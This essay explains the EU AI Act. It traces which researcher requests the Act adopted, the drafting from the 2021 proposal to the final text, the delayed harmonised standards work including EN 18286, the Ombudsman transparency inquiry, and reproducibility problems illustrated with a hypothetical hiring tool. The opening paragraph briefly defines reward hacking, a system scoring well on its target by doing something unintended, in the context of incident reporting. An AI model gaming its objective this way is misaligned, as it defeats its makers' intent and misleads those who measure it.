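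The researchers' smaller requests included records of the computing power used to build a system, measures against automation bias (people's tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking it), clearer benchmarks for reproducible outcomes, and no exemption for systems already in use. They wanted the rules to cover suppliers of multi-purpose components as well as the companies that built products from them. They also wanted developers to record incidents such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measured target by doing something its makers did not want, like the vacuum cleaner that punctured its own bag. This was the closest they came to proposing a rule about goals, and despite their interest in catastrophic risk, they did not ask for a requirement that a system's target match its purpose.

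### Which requests the EU met

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The accompanying *Explanatory Memorandum* reports 1,215 contributions to the consultation, so a match between the law and one submission does not prove that the submission influenced the law.

Several of the smaller requests do match. The proposal grouped security with accuracy and robustness in one set of requirements. Providers must record in their technical documentation the computing resources used to develop and test a system, and Article 14 mentions automation bias. The request for incident reporting was partly met. Providers must tell the authorities about serious incidents once a system is on the market, but nobody outside the company would normally hear about reward hacking that a developer notices and fixes in the laboratory.

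The Commission refused the request for external testing in most cases. More than half of those who gave an opinion on enforcement, especially business associations, preferred self-assessment combined with checks by the authorities after sale. The Commission also noted that independent assessors would need time to build capacity. External assessment remained mainly for AI in products that already needed it, such as medical devices. A company that makes hiring software assesses its own compliance.

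Systemic safety risks also received little attention. Article 15 of the final Act mentions errors that arise when a system interacts with other systems, but each provider assesses its own product, and none has to test how several companies' products behave together. The later chapter on general-purpose models uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models. That chapter also addresses the request about multi-purpose components, which the 2021 proposal had largely left to the makers of finished systems.

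The proposal exempted AI already in use in the EU's large border and policing databases, unless its design or purpose later changed significantly. Article 111 of the final Act gives most other existing high-risk systems a similar exemption. If the software firm starts selling its hiring tool before the high-risk rules apply, it can keep selling the same design afterwards under the Act.

### From the proposal to the final Act

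The European Commission said that the proposal's requirements were "derived from the Ethics Guidelines of the HLEG", the expert group, and that many diligent companies already met them. The Commission had considered options ranging from a voluntary label to duties for every AI system. It chose duties for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, mainly to limit compliance costs. Its internal quality-control board rejected the first version of the impact assessment in December 2020 and accepted a revised one in March 2021. The proposal also dropped the White Paper's sector test and classified systems by their intended purpose.

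The proposal covered only part of what the experts had meant by trustworthy AI. *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha et al., 2021) explained that it sought to give expression to "lawful AI", the component that the guidelines had left aside. The European Parliament had already wanted more, and in October 2020 it had passed a resolution containing its own draft regulation on ethical principles for AI and robotics. The Commission promised to take the resolution into account but did not adopt the draft.

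The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position in December 2022. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) presents it alongside the Commission's and Parliament's texts. The Council added rules for general-purpose AI and narrowed the high-risk category to exclude systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision, a forerunner of the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. It did not add a list of ethical principles.

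The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). Its new Article 4a set out six principles for all AI systems under the law. The principles listed in National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* match the expert group's seven requirements, except that accountability is missing. According to Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act final negotiations can begin after Parliament vote* (2023), the article would have required all operators, meaning the companies and public bodies that supply or use AI, to make "best efforts" to follow the principles.

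A company that tries seriously and fails has not breached a duty of best efforts. Article 4a would have mattered most for systems outside the high-risk category. Suppose the shop chain buys separate software that only schedules interviews, and the software offers every candidate a slot at four in the afternoon, when many parents are collecting children from school. The software is exempt from the high-risk rules, but under Article 4a its maker would at least have had to make an effort towards fairness.

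Parliament's Article 4a would probably have made little difference, because its second paragraph took away most of the ethical principles' legal force. Companies could apply the principles through the law's other provisions, standards and codes of conduct, without any new obligations. High-risk systems would comply by meeting the requirements they already faced.

Negotiators then dropped even this version, and the final Act has no such article. The principles appear instead in recital 27 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*). It lists seven "non-binding ethical principles", again including accountability, and recommends applying them "when possible" in the design and use of AI models. It also says they should serve as a basis for codes of conduct and encourages standards bodies to take them into account. Its summary keeps traceability under transparency but no longer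 mentions reproducibility.

The final Act also dropped the White Paper's assumption that people always choose an AI system's objectives. The 2021 proposal still defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", but the final definition follows the OECD's later wording and covers "explicit or implicit objectives". The legislators nevertheless kept a set of requirements first drafted under the earlier assumption.

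Gabriele Mazzini, the proposal's lead author, complained to Rhys Spence in the interview *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* that Parliament and the Council kept adding obligations and complexity instead of refining the text. He also thought some policymakers had paid too much attention to extreme, hypothetical risks.

### What a recital can do

The articles of an EU regulation create rights, duties and powers. The recitals before them give the legislators' reasons, and courts use them to interpret articles whose meaning is unclear. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that recitals have no binding force and cannot justify a departure from the articles.

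Suppose recruiters can stop the hiring tool only by telephoning the software firm. Once the high-risk rules apply, an authority could fine the firm for failing to meet Article 14, on human oversight. If the firm argued that a telephone line was enough, the authority could cite recital 27, under which people should be able to control and oversee a system appropriately. But it could not fine anybody for breaching the recital itself. Article 14 does not apply to the scheduling software, so the recital gives the authority nothing to enforce there.

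Three recitals (7, 27 and 165) mention the guidelines, according to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026). Recital 165 encourages providers to adopt further requirements from the guidelines voluntarily. Article 95 also mentions them, but only as possible material for voluntary codes of conduct. A principle in the guidelines therefore becomes a duty only if an article requires someone to follow it.

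### Whether product-safety law was the wrong vehicle

Some legal scholars regret that the principles were left out of the binding text. In *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, Sousa e Silva (2024) observes that the Act does not explicitly set out principles, although ideas such as fairness and accountability underlie its rules. Mantelero (2025) considers the lack of central, AI-specific principles a weakness in a law based mainly on risk.

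Product-safety law works well when people agree on what counts as a failure, but they don't agree on what makes a shortlist fair. A software firm that assesses its own hiring tool therefore has to decide for itself what counts as fair, and may do so without noticing. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh's point about misuse adds to the difficulty, because a tool can pass every quality test and still serve a bad purpose.

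The EU had a legal reason to choose a product law over a general code of ethics. It can act only where its treaties give it power, and the Commission based the proposal mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the single market. A product law fits that power more easily.

Supporters of the approach can also reply that an authority can only enforce duties it can check. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) describes the Act as combining the EU's protection of fundamental rights with its certification of products, which turns many concerns from earlier initiatives into enforceable law. The supporters' reply is convincing against Article 4a, because it is hard to imagine how an inspector could have checked whether the maker of scheduling software had made its best efforts towards social and environmental well-being.

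As a general claim, though, the reply is too strong. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, makes principles as broad as fairness and accountability binding, and authorities can fine companies for breaching them. Regulators and courts decide what the principles mean case by case, which is slow, usually happens after the harm, and leaves companies unsure beforehand what will comply. But this approach can deal with a harm that nobody thought to list, which a check against fixed requirements may miss. The EU could have put binding principles alongside the product requirements. Article 4a was too weak to test that combination, because it called only for best efforts and created no new obligations.

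The product requirements are not easy to check either. Mazzini himself doubts whether they are specific enough for so many different uses, especially while harmonised standards are missing, and thinks sector-specific rules might have worked better. An inspector visiting the software firm can't measure "appropriate" human oversight until somebody, most likely the standards bodies, specifies what that means for a hiring tool.

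## Who writes the harmonised standards, and how far they have got

JTC 21 must work out what the Act's broad words mean for a product such as a hiring tool. CEN and CENELEC set up the committee in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act, and its original deadline was April 2025. By early December 2026 it had finished one of the standards the Commission ordered. That standard covers how a company organises its work, while the standards on how an AI system should behave were still drafts.

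### The request and its deadlines

The Commission's request covers ten subjects. Eight concern the AI system and follow Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. The other two are the provider's quality management (Article 17) and conformity assessment (Article 43).

The Commission sent the first version of its request in May 2023, before Parliament and the Council had agreed on the law. In the recitals of the amended request, the Commission describes the 2023 version as addressing the "key technical areas covered by the proposal". The experts therefore began writing detailed rules while the legislators were still changing the law.

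The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which the committee also missed. The original deadline had allowed less than two years for the work. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) puts the average time for a European standard at six years, which the Commission wants to cut to four. Even at that pace, the May 2023 request would not produce standards until May 2027.

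JTC 21 had also chosen to write more of the text itself. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported in September 2024 that the committee had declined to develop two key standards, including the one on risk, jointly with the global standards bodies ISO and IEC. Adopting international standards would have been quicker, and the Commission says it prefers them where they fit the law.

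International standards don't always fit the Act. The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, and rejected it as a way of meeting Article 17 because it has a different understanding of "risk" and a different overall objective. Broadly, the ISO standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own aims, while the Act is about harm to other people. For the software firm from the earlier sections, a tool that passes over parents is a risk to the firm's own aims if it might drive customers away, but the Act is concerned with the parents who lose jobs they could have had, even if customers are happy with the tool.

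In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials from the Commission and the JRC reviewed all the drafts. They found basic problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each was supposed to cover.

### The decision to skip the final vote

A draft European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies collect comments and vote on the text. JTC 21 deals with the comments, and the national bodies then hold a second, formal vote on the result. In 2025 the committee told the Council of the EU that any interested party could comment through its national body.

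CEN and CENELEC shortened this route in October 2025. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, the two bodies would publish it without a formal vote and deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

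The weak point is that the national bodies can approve a draft despite a good objection. Suppose a consumer group notices during an enquiry that a draft would let the software firm test its hiring tool only on applications from men. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway, the first edition will contain the flaw, and the firm can rely on that edition once the Commission has cited it. The Commission could still refuse to cite it, so it would then be up to the Commission, rather than the standards bodies, to stop the flaw.

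CEN-CENELEC called the decision exceptional and temporary. The working groups would still see each draft and comment on it before the enquiry, which would remain open to everyone. The two bodies also said they had consulted the organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. But MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people involved opposed the move. Late standards also cause problems, because companies without them have to guess what the law requires. Still, broad agreement among the participants is the main reason to trust rules that private bodies write, so a procedure with less agreement weakens the case for trusting them.

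### What EN 18286 makes a company do

The first finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems, meaning a company's written procedures, responsibilities and checks for making sure its products meet the requirements. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard explains how organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector, can define, implement and maintain one.

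The standard follows Article 17 of the Act (BSI, *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*, 2026). Among other things, that article requires providers of high-risk systems to write down their strategy for complying with the Act, how they control the design, what tests they run before, during and after development, how they manage data and risks, how they monitor a system after sale and how they report serious incidents. They must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for each of these.

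This means the software firm has to decide in advance what tests an update must pass, who may approve it and what happens when the shop chain reports a problem. A firm with a working quality management system is much more likely to catch a faulty update before it ships.

The tool that copies the recruiters' old habits is a harder case. The firm could record "past hiring decisions" as its target, test the tool's accuracy against those decisions, file the results and have a manager sign them. The firm's procedures might reveal the fault, because Article 17 also covers risk management, and risk under the Act includes harm to fundamental rights. But that depends on how thoroughly the firm checks, and the separate risk management standard, which is meant to cover how to check, isn't finished.

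### Why a standard on procedures came first

Chance seems to have partly determined which draft reached the enquiry stage first. When the draft of EN 18286 got there, Adam Leon Smith noted in his newsletter *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it had overtaken a draft on the logging of AI systems, developed with ISO and IEC. The experts had already agreed on the logging draft, but its ballot was still a few weeks away. With slightly different timing, the logging draft, which covers something the system itself does, might have gone first.

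A standard on procedures is also easier to write. Companies have used ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, for decades, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* lists one annex that compares the draft with ISO 9001 and another that compares it with ISO/IEC 42001. JTC 21 therefore had models to work from. The same text can also serve makers of hospital software and hiring tools, because both need a test plan and someone responsible for it. A standard on behaviour has to specify what to measure and how, and a specification that is right for brain scans is of no use for job applications. The Commission's complaint about the level of detail was probably most serious for drafts of that kind.

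Harmonised standards usually set requirements for products. The checklist that Commission officials use to assess them says that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. EN 18286, the first AI standard, is almost entirely about the company. The Commission can hardly reject it for that, since Article 17 imposes duties on the company and the Commission itself ordered a standard on them.

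### Whether the Official Journal has cited it

EN 18286 gives companies no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and even then the presumption would cover only quality management. Some announcements wrongly imply that companies can already rely on the standard for legal protection. For example, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), from the British national standards body, says that the standard helps organisations manage risk "whilst providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act".

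There is no clear evidence that the Commission had cited any standard for the Act by early December 2026. In February, it told the Ombudsman that it had not yet done so. In June, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, listed EN 18286 as "Not Harmonized". It also recorded that the formal approval vote had closed on 11 June, so this standard did not use the October 2025 shortcut of skipping that vote.

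CEN-CENELEC announced the standard's publication in July, but the European Parliament's research service dates it to October. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the standard as adopted on 12 July and "in force" from 14 October. A standard does not enter into force as a law does, so the October date may mark a later step in the standards bodies' procedure. Neither source for the October date mentions a citation, and the European Commission starts its review only after the standards bodies publish a standard.

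The software firm can therefore buy EN 18286 and follow it, but it should check that the Official Journal cites the standard before relying on it. The lack of a citation matters little for now, because Article 17 does not bind the firm until December 2027.

### The other drafts

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, counts 18 publications by JTC 21 and 35 projects under way in July 2026. These numbers overstate the progress. Many of the publications, such as a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, have no direct role under the Act. The drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment were still under way.

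At least two of these drafts had moved forward. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to the national bodies for enquiry in May. An earlier sheet from Portail Qualité shows that logging was once in the same draft as transparency and human oversight. JTC 21 has since split that draft into three, so a disagreement about oversight no longer delays the part on logging.

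The risk management draft appeared in a German edition in June, but the entry for DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), in the catalogue of the German standards body, now marks that edition as withdrawn without giving a reason. This doesn't mean that JTC 21 has dropped the project, since a national body may simply remove a draft once the comment period is over. In October, the European Parliament's research service still counted everything except EN 18286 as under development. That left less than three months to meet the target the standards bodies had set themselves a year earlier. (For general-purpose models, the Commission has not requested any standards.)

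### How the delay changed the law

Under the original timetable, the rules for hiring tools would have applied from 2 August 2026. The software firm would have had to meet requirements on data, oversight and accuracy within weeks of the publication of EN 18286, which covers none of these subjects in the detail the Commission ordered. It could have chosen its own way to comply, but would have had no cited standard to follow.

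Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 dealt with this by postponing the deadlines. The rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III, including hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Parliament's research service says the legislators adopted the amendment on 29 May 2026, while Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, writes that Parliament adopted it in June. They may be referring to different steps in the procedure.

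Raposo, a legal scholar, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline does not change that. Her description of the postponement is fair, since companies still face the same kind of duties. But the companies needed more time, and it is hard to judge whether the duties are too heavy when nobody yet knows how to meet them.

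The sixteen-month delay will weaken protection for job applicants even after it ends. Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules begin to apply are largely exempt, so each month of postponement increases the number of exempt products.

Even the new dates could be tight. If JTC 21 delivered every draft at the end of 2026 and the Commission took six months to review and cite them, providers of hiring tools would have about five months to adapt. The Commission can write "common specifications" itself as a fallback, but it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and said it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate. In October 2026 it proposed a general reform of standard-setting, which according to The Brussels Times would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may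 use common specifications and let other standards organisations contribute.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies and do much of the work in five working groups. Outsiders cannot easily find out who these experts work for, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person, and CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' employers.

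Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the standards bodies dealing with AI are "heavily skewed towards the tech industry". It counted 143 members, of whom 55% came from companies or consultancies, 16% from universities and 9% from civil society. The article *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* repeats these figures.

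The committee's own figures seem to contradict this. In March 2025 its task group on inclusiveness sent the experts a questionnaire, and the Commission cites the results as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be roughly right, because a self-employed consultant who advises technology companies might tick "independent", while the Observatory would count the same person with business. The results also depend on who chose to answer. The Observatory has asked for the experts' employers and clients to be published, which would settle the matter.

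Headcount is a poor measure of influence. The European Commission points out that Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. Large technology companies are therefore not the only ones with influence on the committee, although small software firms may want lenient rules as much as large ones do.

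Groups also need money to take part, because meetings go on for years. The Commission gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, which has to cover all their work on standards, from toys to machinery. The Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the consumer organisation BEUC accepts that the system has produced more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades, but calls it "ill-equipped" for the risks AI poses to consumers.

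The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry's expertise, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. This is convincing for much of the work. Someone who builds hiring software knows better than most how to measure whether a tool ranks parents lower than other applicants. But they have no special insight into how large a difference society should accept, and their employer has an interest in a generous limit. Bram Vranken of the Observatory similarly objected that the EU is using standards for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias.

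### What the courts have decided

The dispute about openness depends on the legal status of harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the judgment mentioned in the first section, an Irish builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked. The builder argued that the stone did not meet a standard based on a European one. Before answering the Irish court's questions, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether it could interpret the European standard. It held that it could, because a harmonised standard has legal effects and so forms part of EU law.

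If standards are part of the law, people should arguably be able to read them for free. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure based on the rule of law and free access to the law.

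Neither judgment opens the AI drafts to the public. According to the European Commission, a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so until then the standards bodies may sell it like any other publication. The draft of EN 18286 costs at least €149.80 in Germany, according to its entry in DIN's catalogue, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A rejected applicant who wants to know what procedures the software firm should have might need to pay a similar sum. Once the Official Journal cites the standard, the applicant could ask the Commission for a copy.

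The Commission applies the same reasoning to agendas, minutes and experts' contributions. It argues that these are not law, so the Court's ruling cannot create an overriding public interest in disclosing them, and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The first argument is weak as a general point about openness. Anybody can read the EU's bills while Parliament debates them, although they are not yet law either, and the public has most use for a draft while it can still change.

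### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents, and balance the interests represented. It modelled these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

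Teresa Anjinho (2025), the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September. She could examine only the Commission's conduct, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations.

In a defence that the Commission attached to its reply of February 2026, the standards bodies say they have done more to inform the public about the AI standards than is usual for other subjects. They mention a website, a LinkedIn group, ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers, and the public enquiry, at which anybody can comment on a finished draft. But their rules forbid giving working documents to outsiders. Under the code of conduct, participants generally may not reveal who said something in a meeting, or whom that person works for, without consent. When the Observatory asked about secrecy a year before the February 2026 reply, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025)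 cited the same code as evidence of transparency.

There is a reasonable case for some of this confidentiality, because an engineer may admit a product's weakness more freely if the remark will not appear in the press under a company's name. That would justify keeping the discussion private, but it does not explain why the public cannot see a list of members and their employers.

The Commission rejected the rules for expert groups because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would keep out the companies that make AI systems. This reason is hard to reconcile with the Commission's appointment of many company representatives to its High-Level Expert Group on AI. Journalists could count these representatives because the Commission had published the members' names. The Commission could also ask for a list of affiliations without adopting the rule on conflicts of interest.

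In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified several points but that the question of transparency remained open. She noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission had treated that question as settled in its favour.

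Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. But Anjinho also stressed that transparency is important when writing rules that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later under the heading *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

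The Ombudsman therefore did not find that the Commission had failed in its duties, but gave some support to the Observatory's main demand. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the Commission maintains that CEN and CENELEC are responsible for their own internal rules.

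## Reproducibility

The expert group's guidelines treated reproducibility as part of robustness, and in 2020 the Commission proposed making it compulsory for high-risk systems. The AI Act's requirements for those systems do not use the word. It reappeared in 2025 in a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, but there it applies to the tests companies run on a model and no longer to the model's output.

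### What has to come out the same

People use the word "reproducibility" for three different checks. A recruiter at the shop chain could run the hiring tool twice on the same 1,000 applications and see whether it picks the same 100 names. The software firm could train the tool again from scratch on the same data and see whether it gets the same model, which is harder. A university team could run its own test to see whether it agrees with the firm that the tool predicts recruiters' choices well. A tool can pass one check and fail another. For example, a saved model may produce an identical shortlist every time even though the firm could never train the same model again.

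Computer scientists have not agreed on the terms either. The ACM, their largest professional body, used to say "replicability" when a second team got the same result with the first team's materials and "reproducibility" when the second team used its own. It swapped the two definitions in August 2020. The reference entry *Reproducibility* defines the word as the ability of independent investigators to draw the same conclusions by following the original team's documentation. In an essay for the OECD, the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen objects that the usual definitions do not specify what repeating an experiment involves or what counts as the same result. For example, they leave unclear whether running the same code on the same data but on another computer is a different experiment. Measurements from 2025 show that using another computer can be enough to change the result.

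The term "reproducibility" entered AI policy while researchers were worried about their own results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one learning algorithm ten times, changing only the random numbers it started from, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results looked like they came from two different algorithms. Gundersen (2018) describes his survey with Sigbjørn Kjensmo of 400 papers from two leading AI conferences. None of the papers documented everything another team would need, and on average they covered between 20% and 30% of it. Conferences responded with checklists. By 2025 IJCAI, one of the two conferences in the survey, was grading reproducibility. A paper counted as "credible" if it described the set-up well enough for others to repeat the experiments once they had the algorithm and data, and "convincing"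 reproducibility required more.

### From the 2018 draft to the Act

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence took up this concern in its December 2018 draft. It wanted the accuracy of results to be "confirmed and reproduced by independent evaluation", which is the university team's check. In the same paragraph, it also mentioned non-determinism, which affects reruns, and sensitivity to training conditions, which affects retraining. It then claimed that reproducibility guarantees consistent results across different situations and input data. Such consistency is closer to robustness, since a reproducible tool can give the same wrong answer every time to an application in two columns.

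The experts also linked poor reproducibility to discrimination. In their draft checklist, they asked developers what made decisions vary "in same execution conditions" and whether the variation affected fundamental rights. These questions are useful for a hiring tool, because an applicant who gets an interview on one run and a rejection on the next has reason to complain of discrimination as well as inconsistency.

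The final guidelines of April 2019 more clearly defined reliability as working properly across a range of inputs and situations, and reproducibility as whether an AI experiment shows the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions. They also recommended "replication files" so that others could repeat each step of development, from collecting the data to producing the results. The definition of reproducibility fits reruns best, while the replication files would also help with retraining and independent checks.

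In its White Paper of February 2020, the European Commission turned the idea into a possible legal duty by proposing "requirements ensuring that outcomes are reproducible", but it did not define the phrase. "Outcomes" suggests the tool's shortlists more than the firm's experiments, but Belfield and colleagues noted in their response to the White Paper that it could refer to a technique, to individual results or to general patterns of behaviour.

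The requirement was gone by April 2021, when the Commission published its proposal for the Act, so Parliament and the Council cannot have removed it in the negotiations. Neither the proposal nor the final Act mentions reproducibility in the articles that set requirements for high-risk systems. There is no known public explanation. One guess is that the Commission found the requirement too hard to define, since Belfield and colleagues had warned that most AI systems are not deterministic and their outcomes may not be exactly reproducible.

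The law's closest wording to reproducibility is in Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online edition of the text, requires systems to be designed so that they "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This phrase seems much more likely to come from the White Paper's separate requirement that systems be robust and accurate "during all life cycle phases" than from its item on reproducible outcomes. The White Paper's items on errors and on attacks also have clear successors in Article 15, which leaves reproducible outcomes as the only item without one.

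Consistent accuracy also differs in meaning from reproducibility. A tool's accuracy is consistent if its error rate is about the same in January and June, even if the errors affect different people. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, interprets the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements as resilience against disruptions to performance. An unstable shortlist may not count as a disruption if the average result stays the same.

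Another phrase in the Act resembles the 2018 draft but has a different meaning. Article 3 defines testing data as data used for "an independent evaluation of the AI system" to confirm its expected performance before sale. "Independent" here means that the test data is separate from the training data, and the software firm may do the whole evaluation itself.

Article 74 of the AI Act gives authorities some means of repeating a company's work. They can obtain a high-risk system's documentation, its training and test data and, as a last resort, its source code. An authority could use these to train a hiring tool again, for example, but a different shortlist would not by itself prove that the company had broken the law.

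### Why the same input can give different answers

A simple scoring program gives each application a number by a fixed calculation, so reruns usually match. Reruns are less predictable if the software firm builds its tool on a language model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculates how probable each possible token is, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Engineers can turn sampling off by setting a number called the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token.

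Even with the temperature set to zero, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). At this setting, they asked a large open model 1,000 times to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

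The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of the numbers can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Such differences seldom matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first. Since each token depends on those before it, the rest of the answer may then differ too.

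In this experiment, the order of addition varied because the server handled requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. An applicant's score could therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at the time. Horace He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a trial with a smaller model, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

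Different hardware can have a larger effect. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Jiayi Yuan and colleagues also turned sampling off, and varied the number and type of chips and the batch size. The accuracy of one reasoning model, which writes out long chains of steps before it answers, varied by up to 9%. In a long answer, a small rounding difference has more chances to change a token, and that change can affect more of the text that follows.

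A company can therefore make reruns match if it controls its servers, keeps the hardware the same and accepts slower answers. A company that rents access to another company's model depends on that provider to do the same. So a legal duty to make reruns match would have been burdensome for some products, but not impossible to meet.

Retraining adds another source of variation. Before training, the software fills a model with random numbers, and during training it shuffles the examples. Both depend on a random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. If the software firm retrains with a new seed, it should expect a different model. Recording and reusing the seed helps, but differences in hardware and rounding may still lead to a slightly different model.

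### Two training runs, two shortlists

Suppose the software firm trains its tool twice on the same data with different seeds. It tests both versions on 1,000 old applications that were not in the training data. The chain's recruiters had shortlisted 100 of these applicants, and each version finds 70 of them. By this measure the two versions are equally accurate, and the firm could sell either.

But the two shortlists share only 73 names. Both versions score 60 applicants high enough to guarantee them a place. Another 120 applicants have nearly equal scores and compete for the remaining 40 places, so small differences between the versions decide who gets in. If each version in effect picks 40 of these 120 at random, the two selections will have about 13 people in common (40 × 40 ÷ 120). Adding the 60 guaranteed applicants gives 73.

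The other 27 places go to different people, so 54 applicants are on one list but not the other because of a number that nobody at the firm thought about. The accuracy score does not reflect this difference because the recruiters had chosen nine of the 27 people who appear only on the first list and nine of the 27 who appear only on the second.

The firm could save the first version and keep using it. Every rerun would then produce the same 100 names, and the tool would look perfectly reproducible. But the firm would only have made one arbitrary choice permanent, which would not help the 27 people who would have got in under the other seed. It would do more good to train 20 versions, average their scores and tell recruiters which applicants are too close to separate. That costs more, and recruiters might not welcome a list that ends with 120 near-ties.

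A recruiter who reads the same applications on Monday and Friday may well choose differently, so it seems unfair to demand more consistency from software. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) partly accepts this. It argues that an arbitrary decision by one employer is not necessarily a moral wrong, but that it becomes a serious concern when one algorithm shuts the same people out of many opportunities. Perfect reproducibility makes things worse in that case. If 50 chains buy the same unchanging hiring tool, an applicant just below the line may lose 50 chances for the same accidental reason, while 50 inconsistent recruiters would probably have let that person through somewhere.

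The expert group's warning about discrimination needs a similar qualification. If the 54 affected applicants are a fair cross-section of the 120, the selection is arbitrary but doesn't disadvantage any group. But if the training data contained few people returning from several years of childcare, the versions' results might differ more for these applicants than for anyone else, and their chances would depend more heavily on the seed. The firm would notice this only if it retrained the tool and compared the results for different groups.

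Article 15's phrase about consistent performance would probably not require the firm to do that, because the firm could retrain the tool every month, replace 27 names each time and still report the same accuracy.

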